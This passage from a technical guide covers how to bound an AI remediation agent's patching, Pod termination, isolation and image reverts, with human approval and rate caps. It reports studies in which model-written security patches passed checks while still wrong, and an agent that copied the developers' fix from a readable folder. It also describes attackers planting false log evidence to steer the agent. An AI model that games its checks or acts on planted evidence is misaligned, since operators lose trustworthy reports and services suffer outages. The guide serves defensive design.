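A configuration change can also make it safe to delay a patch. If a firewall rule lowers the exposed service's daily chance of compromise from 5% to 0.1%, the shop has time to test the patch for three days. SC Media's commentator calls this state "unpatched and mitigated" and wants teams to track it separately from "unpatched and exposed". The agent should use the lower figure only after testing the rule against variants of the attack, because the estimate depends on how well the rule was tested.

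A vendor's patch can also fix a vulnerability only partially. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists incomplete fixes in three widely used Python packages, PyYAML, Pillow and Django. The PyYAML fix still let attackers run their own code. Most scanners would have missed this because they look up the version number and report that the vendor has fixed the vulnerability. Where a safe exploit test exists, the agent should also run it against a patched copy.

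### Staged rollout

Waiting lets other people find faulty patches, and a staged rollout exposes the faults that appear only in the shop's own system. The agent starts with a canary, a small group of workloads that receives the change before the rest. For the web tier, this is one replica out of four. The rollout pauses while the new replica serves real customers, and monitoring software compares its errors, response times and completed orders with those of the three old replicas over the same minutes. If the new replica does as well as the others, the rollout continues. If it does worse, the rollout software stops the rollout and restores the old image without asking the agent, which may be too quick to dismiss the errors.

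The length of the pause should depend on the number of requests served as well as the time elapsed. Suppose a patch breaks one request in every 1,000. A canary that has served 500 requests has a 61% chance of showing no failures. After 5,000 requests, that chance is below 1%. A memory leak may take hours to appear regardless of traffic, so the agent should keep monitoring after the last stage.

An entry for a rebuilt web image could look like this, again with example numbers. In production the entry is set to "act after approval", so a person approves the whole rollout before the canary starts.

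| Field | Deploy a web image with one updated library |
|---|---|
| Operation | Change the image version in the description to the rebuilt image |
| Target | Web tier |
| Environment | Production |
| Maximum | One replica, then one more, then the last two; one patch a day |
| Conditions | Only the named library and the packages it requires have changed; the service's tests pass; a new scan no longer finds the flaw; each stage has served 5,000 requests and passed the health check |
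| Automatic stop | Errors exceed those of the old replicas by an agreed margin, or a new replica stops reporting |

After an automatic stop the vulnerable image is running again, so the agent has to escalate.

Staging also lowers the threshold for patching without waiting. Suppose a bad patch on one replica does a quarter of the damage it would do on all four, and the canary always catches it. A breach then does twenty times as much damage as a bad patch, and the threshold falls from 0.2% a day to 0.05%. The internal service at 0.1% should now start its rollout immediately instead of waiting three days. Real canaries miss some faults, so the true threshold lies between the two figures. Old replicas stay open to attack until the agent replaces them, so an exposed service should still have a canary but keep the pauses in its rollout short.

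CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024 is the best-known example of what can happen without a staged rollout. CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs deep inside Windows. The update was new detection content (data that defines which behaviour the program looks for), not a patch. The company sent it to all its customers' online Windows machines at about the same time. The content referred to a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20, so the program read memory it shouldn't have and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines went down. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines couldn't stay up long enough to fetch the correction, and staff had to delete the file by hand.

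CrowdStrike's automatic validator passed the file because of a bug. Customers could choose to stay a version or two behind on the program itself, but not on content updates. The company has since introduced staged releases for those too.

A remediation agent could make the same mistake by sending a firewall rule to every service at once because it is "only configuration", although no AI agent was involved in the original incident. Any change to a running system's behavior should go out in stages. The health check must also treat a missing response as a failure, because a machine that crashes on startup can't report an error.

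### Patches that the agent writes

In July 2026, GitHub, which hosts software projects, released a preview of an agent that writes security fixes. According to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026), a developer first assigns the agent an alert. The alert often comes from GitHub's scanner CodeQL, which searches source code for dangerous patterns such as customer input that flows unchecked into a database command. The agent reads the relevant files, writes a fix and runs CodeQL again. If the alert is still there, it tries again. Then it opens a draft pull request for a person to review, typically after two to four minutes.

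GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira says in the Help Net Security interview *GitHub Agentic Autofix* that the agent also runs the project's tests. The scan shows that the dangerous pattern is gone, and the tests show that the program still works in the cases they cover, but neither proves that an attack will fail. According to GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, the agent runs only CodeQL's standard set of queries, so it can't confirm a fix for an alert that came from a customer's own queries or from the extended security set. GitHub also doesn't guarantee the quality of fixes for alerts from other companies' scanners.

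Help Net Security asked Oliveira who is responsible if a fix closes one vulnerability and opens another. He answered that GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, and that customers decide what gets merged. He didn't mention compensation or any other remedy. The customer will have to deal with the outage or breach, so it should record who approved each fix and what evidence they saw. Oliveira also said that customers fixed their backlog of alerts four times faster with an earlier version of the tool than without it, but this doesn't show how many of the fixes were correct.

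Independent researchers have measured how often such patches are wrong. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, gave agents 112 past security bugs from 84 open-source projects. They tested the patches first with an input that triggers the flaw, then with tests, hidden from the agent, that the project's developers had written for their own fix. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, gave 11 agents 213 tasks in C and C++. They generated many variants of each attack, as well as harmless inputs, and compared the patched program's output with that of a carefully checked reference fix. *SoK* (2026), a review of the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, includes a manual inspection of patches that had passed all automatic checks.

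| Patches | Check already passed | Share that a stricter check rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Le and colleagues) | Original exploit test | 33% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol (Shen and colleagues) | Original exploit test | 39% |
| Claude Code (*SoK*) | All automatic checks | 38% |
| One of Team Atlanta's patching agents (*SoK*) | All automatic checks | 46% |

In another experiment, *P2Patch* (2026), an automated attacker got past patches that the system had already accepted in 41% of runs.

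These figures probably overstate the risk for ordinary web code. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies far from where the program crashes, and a developer's test can reject a different but acceptable fix. Newer models also do better. In Le and colleagues' experiment, the share of rejected patches was 44% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.0. But more attempts may not help much, since all 11 agents failed on 67 of Shen and colleagues' tasks and a budget five times larger hardly raised the success rate. A team that merged every fix that stopped the exploit would still accept many bad ones.

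Some of the bad patches stop a symptom but leave the underlying flaw in place. In mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, the compiler packed a function's arguments wrongly, and the program crashed later when it tried to read them. The developers corrected the compiler, whereas the agent added a check where the program crashed. The check stopped the reported attack, but a similar command still triggered the flaw, and some valid inputs silently gave wrong answers.

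A patch can also fix a vulnerability by refusing legitimate requests. Le and colleagues give an example from PHP, where a function that makes lists of numbers crashed on one odd combination of inputs. A patch that rejects mixed inputs stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects a number combined with text such as "0", which PHP is meant to accept.

Existing tests rarely catch either mistake. In Le and colleagues' comparison of three models, about 95% to 97% of patches passed the project's old tests, but only 44% to 61% passed the developers' new ones. Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, examined 319 model-written patches for Java programs and found that success varied with the kind of flaw, from 45% for infinite loops to zero for input validation, which a web shop depends on.

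An agent does better when it only has to adapt an existing, correct fix to an older version of the program. In *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026), a tool called PortGPT did this successfully in 36 of 45 cases, as judged by an exploit test and a developer's test. The agent should therefore look for a maintainer's fix before writing its own.

When the agent does write code, the shop can demand stronger evidence than a clean scan. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) tests each patch with an exploit that must work on the original program, fail after the patch, and work again once the patch is removed. The last step rules out other reasons for the failure, such as a service that wasn't running. All 23 patches in that small trial passed. But the results came from the agent's own record of what it had run, and nobody repeated the tests, so the shop should run them itself.

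The next step is to attack the patch with new variants. *P2Patch* does this in a loop, and each new version of the patch must block every attack that succeeded before. On attacks the system had not seen, this raised the score for closing the vulnerability from 0.781 to 0.847, so some attacks still got through. Shen and colleagues' comparison of outputs on harmless inputs is also useful, but a team has no reference fix to compare with. The team can instead replay ordinary requests against the old and new versions and ask a developer to explain every difference.

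The agent must not be able to change the tests or the software that runs them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an early experiment on PHP in which the patched program was used to judge its own test results. Le and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier version of their own set-up, where the agent could read a folder containing the developers' fix and copied that fix.

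Even with this evidence, agent-written code for production should stay at the propose level for now. This is stricter than the "act after approval" level that the shop's table gives to patches in general. The reviewer's main job is to find the cause of the flaw and check that the patch corrects that cause. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes such expert review as usually reliable but too slow for today's backlogs. For the most urgent flaws, a tested blocking rule can give the reviewer a day or two to check the patch.

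## Bounding what the agent may terminate

When a remediation agent suspects that an intruder is inside a running container, it can stop the container without waiting for a patch. On Kubernetes, this usually means deleting the container's Pod with one short command. How much that command destroys depends on settings that the team should choose beforehand.

### How Kubernetes deletes a Pod

By default a deletion takes up to about 30 seconds. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes these steps:

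1. The agent requests the deletion, and Kubernetes records a deadline 30 seconds away. This interval is the grace period.
2. If the developers wrote a shutdown script (a preStop hook), Kubernetes runs it inside the container.
3. Kubernetes sends a TERM signal to the main process in each container. TERM is a request to stop, so the program can still finish the order it is handling and close its files.
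4. Meanwhile, load balancers stop sending new requests to the Pod, and the controller starts a replacement from the same image.
5. If anything is still running at the deadline, Kubernetes sends a KILL signal, which no program can catch or ignore. It then deletes its record of the Pod.

The grace period also helps the intruder. Only the main process receives TERM, so a program that the intruder started alongside it may go on copying data until the deadline. The agent can set the grace period to zero, but then Kubernetes deletes its record of the Pod without waiting for confirmation that the containers have stopped. According to the documentation, they "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely". The intruder's program could then keep running after the Pod has disappeared from the list of running Pods, where a security team would look for it.

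Falco Talon, an open-source tool that responds to security alerts in Kubernetes, nevertheless uses a default grace period of zero. It follows written rules and contains no language model, but an agent could call its operations, which Falco Talon's *Actionners* lists, as typed actions. For a suspect web replica, it is safer to cut off its network first and then delete it with a short grace period, such as five seconds.

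Stopping only the container's main process removes less than deleting the Pod. Kubernetes normally restarts the container in the same Pod, immediately the first time and then after increasing delays of up to five minutes. The Pod's temporary storage survives the restart, along with any files the intruder left there.

### What survives and what is lost

The replacement Pod has the same image, settings and passwords as the old one, so the attacker can often return the same way. Suppose a replacement takes 30 seconds to start and the attacker's script breaks into it 30 seconds later. An agent that terminates the Pod at every detection would do so 60 times an hour without getting rid of the attacker. If the same alert returns on a replacement within an hour, the agent should stop terminating and escalate. Someone then has to fix the weakness the attacker used, change the passwords, or replace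 the image if it is suspect.

Terminating a Pod destroys its memory and local files, including any attack program held only in memory and any logs not copied elsewhere. Customers whose sessions existed only in that Pod have to log in again. A program that receives the KILL signal halfway through a write can leave a half-finished file on shared storage, or a message taken from a queue but never processed.

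### Collecting evidence first

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020) is joint advice from the cyber agencies of five countries. It advises responders to collect logs and other traces first, then act without alerting the intruder, who might otherwise hide their tracks or do something worse, such as setting off ransomware. CISA (2020) also lists acting too early as a common misstep. The advice predates remediation agents and isn't specific to containers, but an agent that terminates workloads at the first alert makes the same mistake faster than a person could.

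Falco Talon can save a Pod's logs, download a file, or record the Pod's network traffic or system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system). By default, it saves only the last 20 lines of the log and five seconds of traffic or system calls, which is much too little for an investigation. A team should set larger values. It should also copy logs continuously to an outside server so that the agent doesn't have to save them during an attack. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises keeping logs for at least a year.

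Downloading a file requires permission to run commands inside the Pod. An intruder who controls the container might see the command, or might have replaced the program that carries it out. A checkpoint avoids this problem because software outside the container makes the copy.

A checkpoint is a copy of a running container, including the memory of all its processes and every file changed since the container started. The container keeps running. According to CRIU, the project behind the copying software, investigators can restore the copy in a sealed environment or use a tool called checkpointctl to examine its memory, open files and network connections. Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API* lists checkpointing as a beta feature that is on by default, but it works only if the machine's container software supports it.

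The design document, Kubernetes' *KEP-2008*, describes several limits that matter for automation:

- The copy takes longer the more memory the container uses, and Kubernetes gives up after two minutes unless the request sets another limit.
- Each copy goes onto the disk of the machine that runs the container. An agent that makes many copies and never moves them can fill the disk and make the machine unhealthy.
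- Kubernetes copies one container at a time, so the other containers in a Pod keep changing in the meantime.
- Copying often fails if the container uses a graphics processor.

The copy also contains any passwords and encryption keys that were in memory, so the agent should be able to create one but not read it. Usually only cluster administrators can reach the checkpoint interface. The agent should not get administrator rights just for this purpose, so a small separate program should make the copy on request and move it to protected storage. On a virtual machine, a disk snapshot is easier to get, but it ordinarily doesn't include the memory.

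Sometimes even two minutes is too long. An intruder who copies customer records out at one gigabit per second takes 15 gigabytes in that time, so the agent should cut off the network before it makes the checkpoint. If a program is encrypting files on a shared disk, a network rule on the Pod may not stop it, because the host machine usually handles the connection to the disk. Terminating first is reasonable in that case, but it needs its own entry in the list of actions, which applies only when shared files are being encrypted.

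Most intrusions leave more time than that. The security vendor Palo Alto Networks claims that AI-supported attacks now unfold in as little as 25 minutes, and even then a two-minute checkpoint would take less than a tenth of that time. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to balance quick recovery against the need to watch the attacker or investigate thoroughly, but it doesn't set an order. A team has to decide before an attack which signs of harm justify losing the evidence, because it can't leave that decision to the agent during one.

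### Isolating and pausing

Pausing a workload freezes all its processes in memory, while isolating it leaves them running. The table compares both with terminating one replica of a web service.

| | Terminate | Isolate | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to about 30 seconds by default | Usually seconds | Usually under a second |
| Evidence | Destroys memory and local files | Keeps both, unless the intruder's program deletes them | Keeps both |
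| Effect on the service | One replica fewer until the replacement is ready | One replica fewer until the agent restores the network or arranges a replacement | One replica fewer, and its open requests hang |
| Reversibility | Nobody can recover the memory | Remove the network rule | Resume the processes, though their connections may have timed out |

Isolation is usually the best first step for a suspected intrusion in a web replica, because it limits the damage quickly and the agent can reverse it if the alarm was false. However, Falco Talon's isolation action blocks only outgoing connections, so an intruder who controls the container through incoming web requests can keep sending commands and receiving data in the replies. The action also takes a list of addresses that stay reachable, and the documented default is `0.0.0.0/0`, which means every IPv4 address. Taken literally, the default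 settings would block nothing, so a team should write its own list. It should also check that the rule works, including on connections that are already open, because some network software doesn't close them when a new rule arrives.

An isolation rule can also cut off every replica of a service when it is aimed at only one, because Kubernetes applies network rules by label and replicas normally carry the same labels. To prevent this, the agent should first change the suspect Pod's labels so that the rule selects only that Pod. If it changes the label that the controller uses to count replicas, the controller stops counting the Pod and starts a replacement, while the suspect Pod keeps running in quarantine. This restores the service to full capacity and preserves the evidence, but the replacement is as vulnerable as the original.

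Pausing would preserve memory even better, but it is harder to do. Falco Talon has no pause action, and in the checkpoint design, freezing a whole Pod is only an idea for a future version. Some container software can freeze a single container on its host machine, but Kubernetes may then undo the pause. If the container has a liveness probe (a regular test of whether the program still works), a frozen program fails it, and Kubernetes restarts the container, destroying its memory. An isolated program can also fail its probe if the test depends on reaching the database. The agent should therefore make the checkpoint soon after isolating the Pod, before a restart can destroy the memory.

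### False alarms among healthy containers

Even a good detector raises many false alarms, because healthy containers greatly outnumber compromised ones. The following numbers are illustrative. A company runs 10,000 containers, and intruders compromise five of them each day. The detector catches 95% of the compromised containers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the healthy ones each day. If the agent terminates every container that the detector flags, it kills 4.75 compromised containers and about 10 healthy ones on an average day. The chance that a flagged container is really compromised is

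$$\frac{5 \times 0.95}{5 \times 0.95 + 9{,}995 \times 0.001} \approx \frac{4.75}{14.75} \approx 32\%$$

Most companies presumably have fewer than five compromised containers a day. If a company had one a week, the same detector would lead the agent to kill about 74 healthy containers for each compromised one. Detecting every compromised container would barely change this ratio. For nine out of ten flags to be correct in the original example, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.005% of healthy containers a day.

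The harm from a wrong kill depends on the workload. With the original numbers, the agent kills about 2.1 healthy containers for each compromised one, so automatic termination is worthwhile only if a correct kill prevents, on average, more than 2.1 times the damage that a wrong one causes. A correct kill should easily meet that threshold for a web replica, where a wrong kill causes only a few failed page loads. But it prevents little damage if the attacker returns a minute later. Isolation often prevents as much damage as termination and does less harm when the alarm is false.

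A second check helps more than a slightly better detector. Suppose it confirms 90% of the compromised containers that the first detector flagged and 5% of the healthy ones. The agent would then act correctly about 4.3 times a day and wrongly once every two days. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which they often don't. For example, a nightly backup that opens a shell and sends out a lot of data could trigger one alarm for the shell and another for the traffic.

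In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) built a system that must consult at least two sources of evidence before it reaches a verdict on a suspicious computer. On eight days of login records containing staged attacks, 91% of its positive verdicts were correct, and it found 87% of the attacks. These were logins between ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence about containers. The 91% would also fall in a network where attacks are rarer. Vallabhaneni and colleagues require a person's approval before the system disconnects a computer.

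### Caps on kills

A faulty update might also make the detector flag every container that runs a common program. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike content update reached millions of machines at once. Without a cap, the agent would start terminating all 10,000 containers as fast as the alarms arrived.

Suppose the company runs 500 services with 20 replicas each, and the agent may terminate two replicas per service per hour. If no other faults occur, every service keeps at least 18 replicas during the first hour, so customers may hardly notice. But the agent can still terminate 1,000 healthy replicas in that hour and continue in the next. The company therefore also needs a cap on terminations across all services.

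The false-alarm example, which produces about 15 alarms a day, or 0.6 an hour, suggests a cap of four kills an hour. If alarms arrive independently, five or more will fall in the same hour about once in 2,300 hours, or roughly four times a year, so the cap would rarely interfere on normal days. It would also limit a broken detector to four healthy containers. When the agent reaches the cap, it should stop terminating containers until a person has looked at the alarms. If the count reset each hour instead, the agent could kill 96 containers a day.

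The cap also stops the agent during a real attack on 200 containers. That is a drawback, but the agent can't reliably distinguish such an attack from a broken detector, and a person needs to know about either one immediately. That person can then raise the cap for the services under attack.

Falco Talon's termination settings don't include an hourly cap. They include an optional minimum number of healthy replicas, which prevents the tool from taking down a whole service at once but not from killing replicas one after another all day. If each replacement is ready after 30 seconds, a faulty detector could cause 120 kills an hour without violating the minimum.

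### Disruption budgets

In Kubernetes, the owner of a service can set a minimum with a disruption budget, which states how many replicas must stay available, for instance three of the web tier's four. When software asks to evict a Pod, Kubernetes deletes the Pod with its normal grace period if the budget allows it. Otherwise Kubernetes refuses, and the software can try again later. Kubernetes' *API-initiated Eviction* notes that if a service has no budget, Kubernetes allows every eviction.

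The check applies only to evictions. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* warns that deleting a Pod directly, or deleting the description that keeps the Pods running, bypasses the budget. A team using Falco Talon could easily miss this difference. The permissions listed for its terminate action include deleting Pods, so the budget doesn't constrain it, but its drain action, which empties a host machine, uses evictions and so respects the budget.

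Kubernetes has separate permissions for evicting and deleting Pods. The agent's account should have only the eviction permission, so the earlier entry for a hung web replica should list "evict one Pod" as its operation instead of "delete one Pod". The account must also not have permission to change the budget. A rate cap is still necessary because a budget doesn't limit the number of evictions in a day.

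A budget can also block an eviction that the team wants. If replacements never become ready, perhaps because the image is broken, Kubernetes may keep refusing to evict even a compromised Pod. The Kubernetes documentation suggests pausing the automation and investigating, or waiting and then deleting the Pod directly. An agent should isolate the Pod and leave any direct deletion to a person. It should also wait longer after each refusal before trying again. In *Bug 1733708*, Choudhary (2019) reported a controller sending more than 400 failing eviction requests a second to a cluster running Red Hat's version of Kubernetes.

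### Provoking kills from outside

An attacker who learns what triggers the agent can use it to cause an outage, perhaps without breaking in. Suppose the online shop's web tier shows a preview of any link that a customer posts. The attacker posts a link to an address on a public list of malicious sites. A web replica fetches the page, the sensor reports a connection to a malicious address, and the agent kills the replica. Four such requests every 30 seconds, spread across the replicas, could keep the whole web tier down.

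With a cap of one kill in ten minutes, the attacker can remove one of the four replicas for 30 seconds out of every 600, an average loss of about 1% of capacity. The second check should also be something an outside request can't trigger, such as an unknown program running in the container. An attacker might also write false evidence into the logs the agent reads, so the limits can't depend on the agent's judgement.

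An attacker could also exploit the company-wide cap by using it up with four decoy alarms just before attacking a different service. The agent should therefore alert a person as soon as it reaches the cap, and isolation should have a separate cap so that the agent can still isolate replicas. Isolation still needs a limit because isolating all four replicas would take the shop offline, just as killing them would.

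The shop's table of permission levels already bars the agent from terminating a web replica by itself while a security alert is open. For a suspected intrusion, the shop could add this entry at the "act within limits" level. The numbers are examples.

| Field | Isolate a suspect web replica |
|---|---|
| Operation | Give the Pod a quarantine label; block its traffic in both directions; request a checkpoint; save its logs |
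| Target | Web tier |
| Environment | Production |
| Maximum | One Pod in ten minutes, three in a day |
| Conditions | Two independent checks point to an intrusion; the other three replicas are healthy; the same alert has not appeared on a replacement within the last hour |
| Afterwards | Escalate; a person decides whether to terminate the Pod |

Some Pods should be off limits even to this entry. An example rule from Falco, the sensor that Falco Talon responds to, excludes the parts of the cluster that run Kubernetes and the sensor. It only adds a "suspicious" label to the other Pods, a sensible setting for an agent's first weeks. Vallabhaneni and colleagues propose first simulating each containment step on a copy of the network, so that the system doesn't disconnect the only server that translates names into network addresses. They report no test of the simulation. A fixed list of such servers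 that the agent may never touch would be simpler.

### Databases and other stateful services

A stateful service keeps data or sessions that a fresh copy can't recreate. Its replicas often aren't interchangeable, even if they look that way to an agent. In many databases, one replica accepts all the writes and the others copy from it. If the agent kills the one that accepts writes, another has to take over, and it may lack the most recent writes.

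Some databases also accept writes only while a majority of their replicas, called a quorum, is running. With three replicas, the quorum is two. If a hardware fault has already taken one down and the budget requires two, Kubernetes will refuse to evict another, because unplanned failures also count against the budget. A direct deletion would go through, and the database would stop accepting writes.

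A forced deletion can do lasting damage. Kubernetes runs many databases under a controller called a StatefulSet, which gives each replica a fixed name and normally waits for a replica to stop completely before starting its replacement. A forced deletion frees the name immediately, so the replacement can start while the old replica is still running on a machine that has lost contact with the cluster. Both may then write to the same data. By default, Falco Talon's termination action does not exempt StatefulSets, and its grace period of zero makes the deletion a forced one. Anyone who connects an agent to this tool should change both defaults first.

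A budget alone isn't enough protection for these services. Kubernetes' *KEP-4563*, a proposal for a safer kind of eviction, notes that evictions ignore what the application is doing and that a budget is the only standard protection its owner has. A budget counts replicas without checking whether one is halfway through a backup. The agent should therefore have no right to evict Pods from the shop's production database, as at the "observe" level in the table. If it suspects an intrusion there, it can save logs and call the database team, who know which replica is safe to stop.

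The same caution applies to services that run long sessions but store no permanent data. *Controlling Disruption*, from the documentation for Agones, a system for running online game servers on Kubernetes, advises a grace period as long as the game session if the server can shut down properly within an hour. Otherwise, the server's owner should set eviction to "Never".

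## Reverting to a known-good image

Isolating or terminating a suspect web replica doesn't help for long if the intruder's code is in the image, because the replacement starts from the same image. The agent then has to move the service to a different image, which it can do safely only if the team has kept earlier images and recorded how it built them.

### The life of a golden image

A golden image is an approved, hardened template from which a company starts its workloads. Hardening means removing programs the workload doesn't need and turning off unsafe settings. The shop might keep one golden image with an operating system and a web server, and build every release of its web tier on it. Each release then goes through the same steps as the golden image.

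A build system makes the image from a build file that specifies the exact version of every package, and nobody edits the image by hand. The system also writes a build record, or provenance, which lists the source code, builder and settings used to make the image.

A scanner then examines the result. The main official guidance on containers is SP 800-190, which NIST (2017) summarised in a bulletin. Sysdig's *NIST 800-190 Application Security Guide* lists the image problems that SP 800-190 covers: known vulnerabilities, bad settings, embedded malware, passwords stored in plain text, and images from untrusted sources.

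If the image passes, the build system signs it. Anyone can check the signature, but only the holder of the signing identity can produce it. A valid signature therefore shows who approved this exact content, but not whether the content is safe. A public log can also show when it was approved.

The team stores signed images in a registry, a server that the cluster downloads them from. The agent needs to read the registry but should not have permission to upload to it.

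Each image also needs an expiry date. On that date, or earlier if someone finds a serious flaw, the team removes the image from the approved list, and the cluster should then refuse to start it. NIST's guidance, as Synopsys quotes it, recommends "preventing noncompliant images from being run". Deleting the image from the registry is less effective because copies can remain in caches, and it also removes the original, which investigators may still need.

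Old releases can become unsafe while they are stored in the registry. If a researcher publishes a flaw in a library that the last five releases share, none of the five is a safe target for a revert. The team can avoid this by rebuilding its two previous releases whenever it patches the current one. This takes build and test time for software that nobody is running, but it is probably the way to have a usable image ready during an attack that takes the least work.

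### Why the agent should name an image by its digest

A tag is a label such as `web:41` or `latest`, and anyone with upload rights can move it to a different image. A digest is a fingerprint calculated from the image's content, so it changes if the content changes.

In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that they uploaded malware to the Docker Hub registry under the tags `0.69.4` and `latest`. Aqua cleaned up, and early the next morning the attackers pointed `latest` at malicious content again. A company that pulled `latest` that week could get password-stealing malware without changing its own files. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) lists users who referred to Trivy images by digest as unaffected.

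A digest guarantees that the cluster gets the same bytes every time, but not that those bytes are safe. It also doesn't cover anything the image downloads when it starts, such as a plugin. Some users of the Trivy scanner had a similar problem. They had pinned the exact version of an add-on that runs the scanner on GitHub, but versions from before April 2025 fetched a second add-on by its movable tag, and for about four hours that tag pointed to malware.

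### Five tests for a known-good image

Software can apply each of these tests without a language model. An image has to pass all five, and missing information counts as a failure.

| Test | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| Signature and build record | The expected identity signed this digest; the record lists the expected repository, builder and build file |
| Clean origin | The signing log shows a time before the suspected compromise, or an investigator has shown the sources to be clean |
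| Exploited flaws | As of today, no package in the image has a flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities |
| Data format | The database versions that the image supports include the current one |
| Expiry | The expiry date has not passed |

Malicious software can pass the signature test. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for protecting software builds. Its *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) analyses an attack of 11 May 2026 on TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. The attackers proposed a code change, and a badly configured job ran their code with the project's rights. That code planted files in a cache that the official release job later used. The planted code then copied a credential from the release job's memory and used it to sign and publish 84 malicious package files. The build records contained the right repository, builder and workflow,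 so a check for the expected builder would have passed.

To make the test harder to fool, the software should also require that the build finished successfully, because both release jobs that published the malicious files had ended in failure. The team can also use a build platform that meets SLSA's Build Level 3, which forbids one build from tampering with another's cache and keeps the platform's signing keys out of reach. The platform behind the TanStack packages did not meet that level. SLSA also recommends independent rebuilds, in which someone else builds the same source on separate machines and compares the results. A rebuild would expose a poisoned cache, but if the source depends on a malicious package, both builds will contain it.

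The clean-origin test depends on reliable timestamps. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the attackers in the Trivy attack copied the authors, dates and messages of old code changes onto their malicious ones, so some of these appeared to be years old. The software should therefore use the times in the signing log and ignore the dates in the source history.

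An investigator should also choose the cut-off date and record it where the agent can read it but not change it. GitHub's advisory shows how to confirm that Trivy 0.69.2 was signed on 1 March, before the attack of 19 March, but Aqua Security dates the attackers' first foothold in the release process to late February. A late-February cut-off would reject both 0.69.2 and 0.69.3, the two versions the advisory recommends, unless someone had shown their sources to be clean.

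The data-format test guards against a fault unrelated to security. Snowflake's *INC0148543* (2025) reports that the cloud database company's customers had trouble running queries in several regions for about 13 hours on 16 December 2025. The preliminary explanation was that a new release had changed a database format in a way that older releases couldn't handle, so operations failed with version errors. Reverting to older software doesn't help after such a change. Ten months earlier, after a faulty update to a different service, Snowflake (2025) reverted to the previous release and told some customers to expect improvements while the work continued.

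To make the test possible, each release can list the lowest and highest database versions it supports. The shop can also keep more releases usable by changing the database in two steps. It adds the new field first, and removes the old one only when no release it might return to needs it.

An image with no known-exploited flaw still needs the expiry test, because the catalogue includes only flaws that attackers have already been caught using. Scribe Security's *NIST Application Container Security Initiative* describes a tool that turns parts of NIST's guidance into automatic checks, including one that blocks stale images. During an outage, an image that expired yesterday may still be the best one available, and a person can decide to accept it.

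### Three versions and no safe choice

Suppose a sensor reports that the shop's web tier is sending passwords to an unknown address. All four replicas run version 42, which the shop built yesterday with a JavaScript library that attackers had taken over. Version 41 contains no hijacked libraries, but its photo-resizing library has a flaw that attackers are exploiting, and the shop released version 42 to fix it. Version 40 is older than both the photo library and a database change that split the customer's address into two fields.

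| Test | Version 42 | Version 41 | Version 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and build record | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Clean origin | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Exploited flaws | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Data format | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Expiry | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If the agent reverts to the last signed image, it redeploys version 42, the running version, and restarts the malware. That image has a valid signature because the shop's own build system signed it with the malicious library already inside. If the agent excludes the running version, it deploys version 41, which has a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. If it also excludes images with exploited vulnerabilities, it deploys version 40, which may fail at checkout or save addresses in the wrong field.

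A better rule forms the set of images that pass everything,

$$G = \{\,v : v \text{ passes all five tests}\,\}$$

and reverts to the newest image in $G$. Here $G$ is empty, so the agent should isolate, start a rebuild and escalate.

The agent's isolation entry covers only one replica, and all four contain the malware, so a person has to choose what happens to the rest. They can take the shop offline, or they can let the web tier reach only the database and the payment service, which stops the passwords from leaving but keeps the malware running next to customer data. They can also run version 41 behind a firewall rule that blocks attacks on the photo library. If the shop has already tested such a rule, the last option is probably best, but choosing it means knowingly waiving one of the five tests, which the agent shouldn't have the authority to do.

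Meanwhile, the agent can prepare version 43 from the source of version 42, with the malicious library set back to its last clean release. It shouldn't use the build system that made version 42 until someone has checked that system, since the library may have run during the build and poisoned the cache. Version 43 is newer than the compromise, so it can pass the clean-origin test only if an investigator confirms its sources. Version 43 then goes through the same package comparison, approval and staged rollout as any other rebuilt image.

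### A "last known good" that was bad

Many deployment systems save whatever last worked and return to it after a failure. Azure Front Door, the Microsoft network through which many websites receive their visitors' requests, did this with configuration. It sent each change out in stages with health checks, and a completed rollout updated a "last known good" snapshot for automatic rollback. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe how a faulty configuration passed every check on 29 October 2025, because the crash it caused came later, during a background clean-up. By then the system had saved the faulty configuration as the last known good one. (Microsoft's earlier review had said that a software defect let the change bypass validation.)

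InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) reports that engineers began deploying a "last known good" configuration at 17:40 UTC and confirmed recovery at 00:05, almost six and a half hours later. Each crashed server had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations from scratch, which Tiwari and colleagues say took about 4.5 hours.

The fault was in configuration rather than an image, and no attacker was involved. But the same method would label a malicious image known-good even more easily, because a website can work normally while malware copies its passwords. A completed rollout should therefore never be enough to make an image known-good. The team should also keep several earlier digests instead of overwriting a single one. Microsoft has since made it easier to return to any earlier snapshot and set a goal of recovering in under ten minutes. The shop should rehearse a revert and time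 it, because a plan that assumes ten minutes is dangerous if reverting really takes five hours.

### What a revert leaves in place

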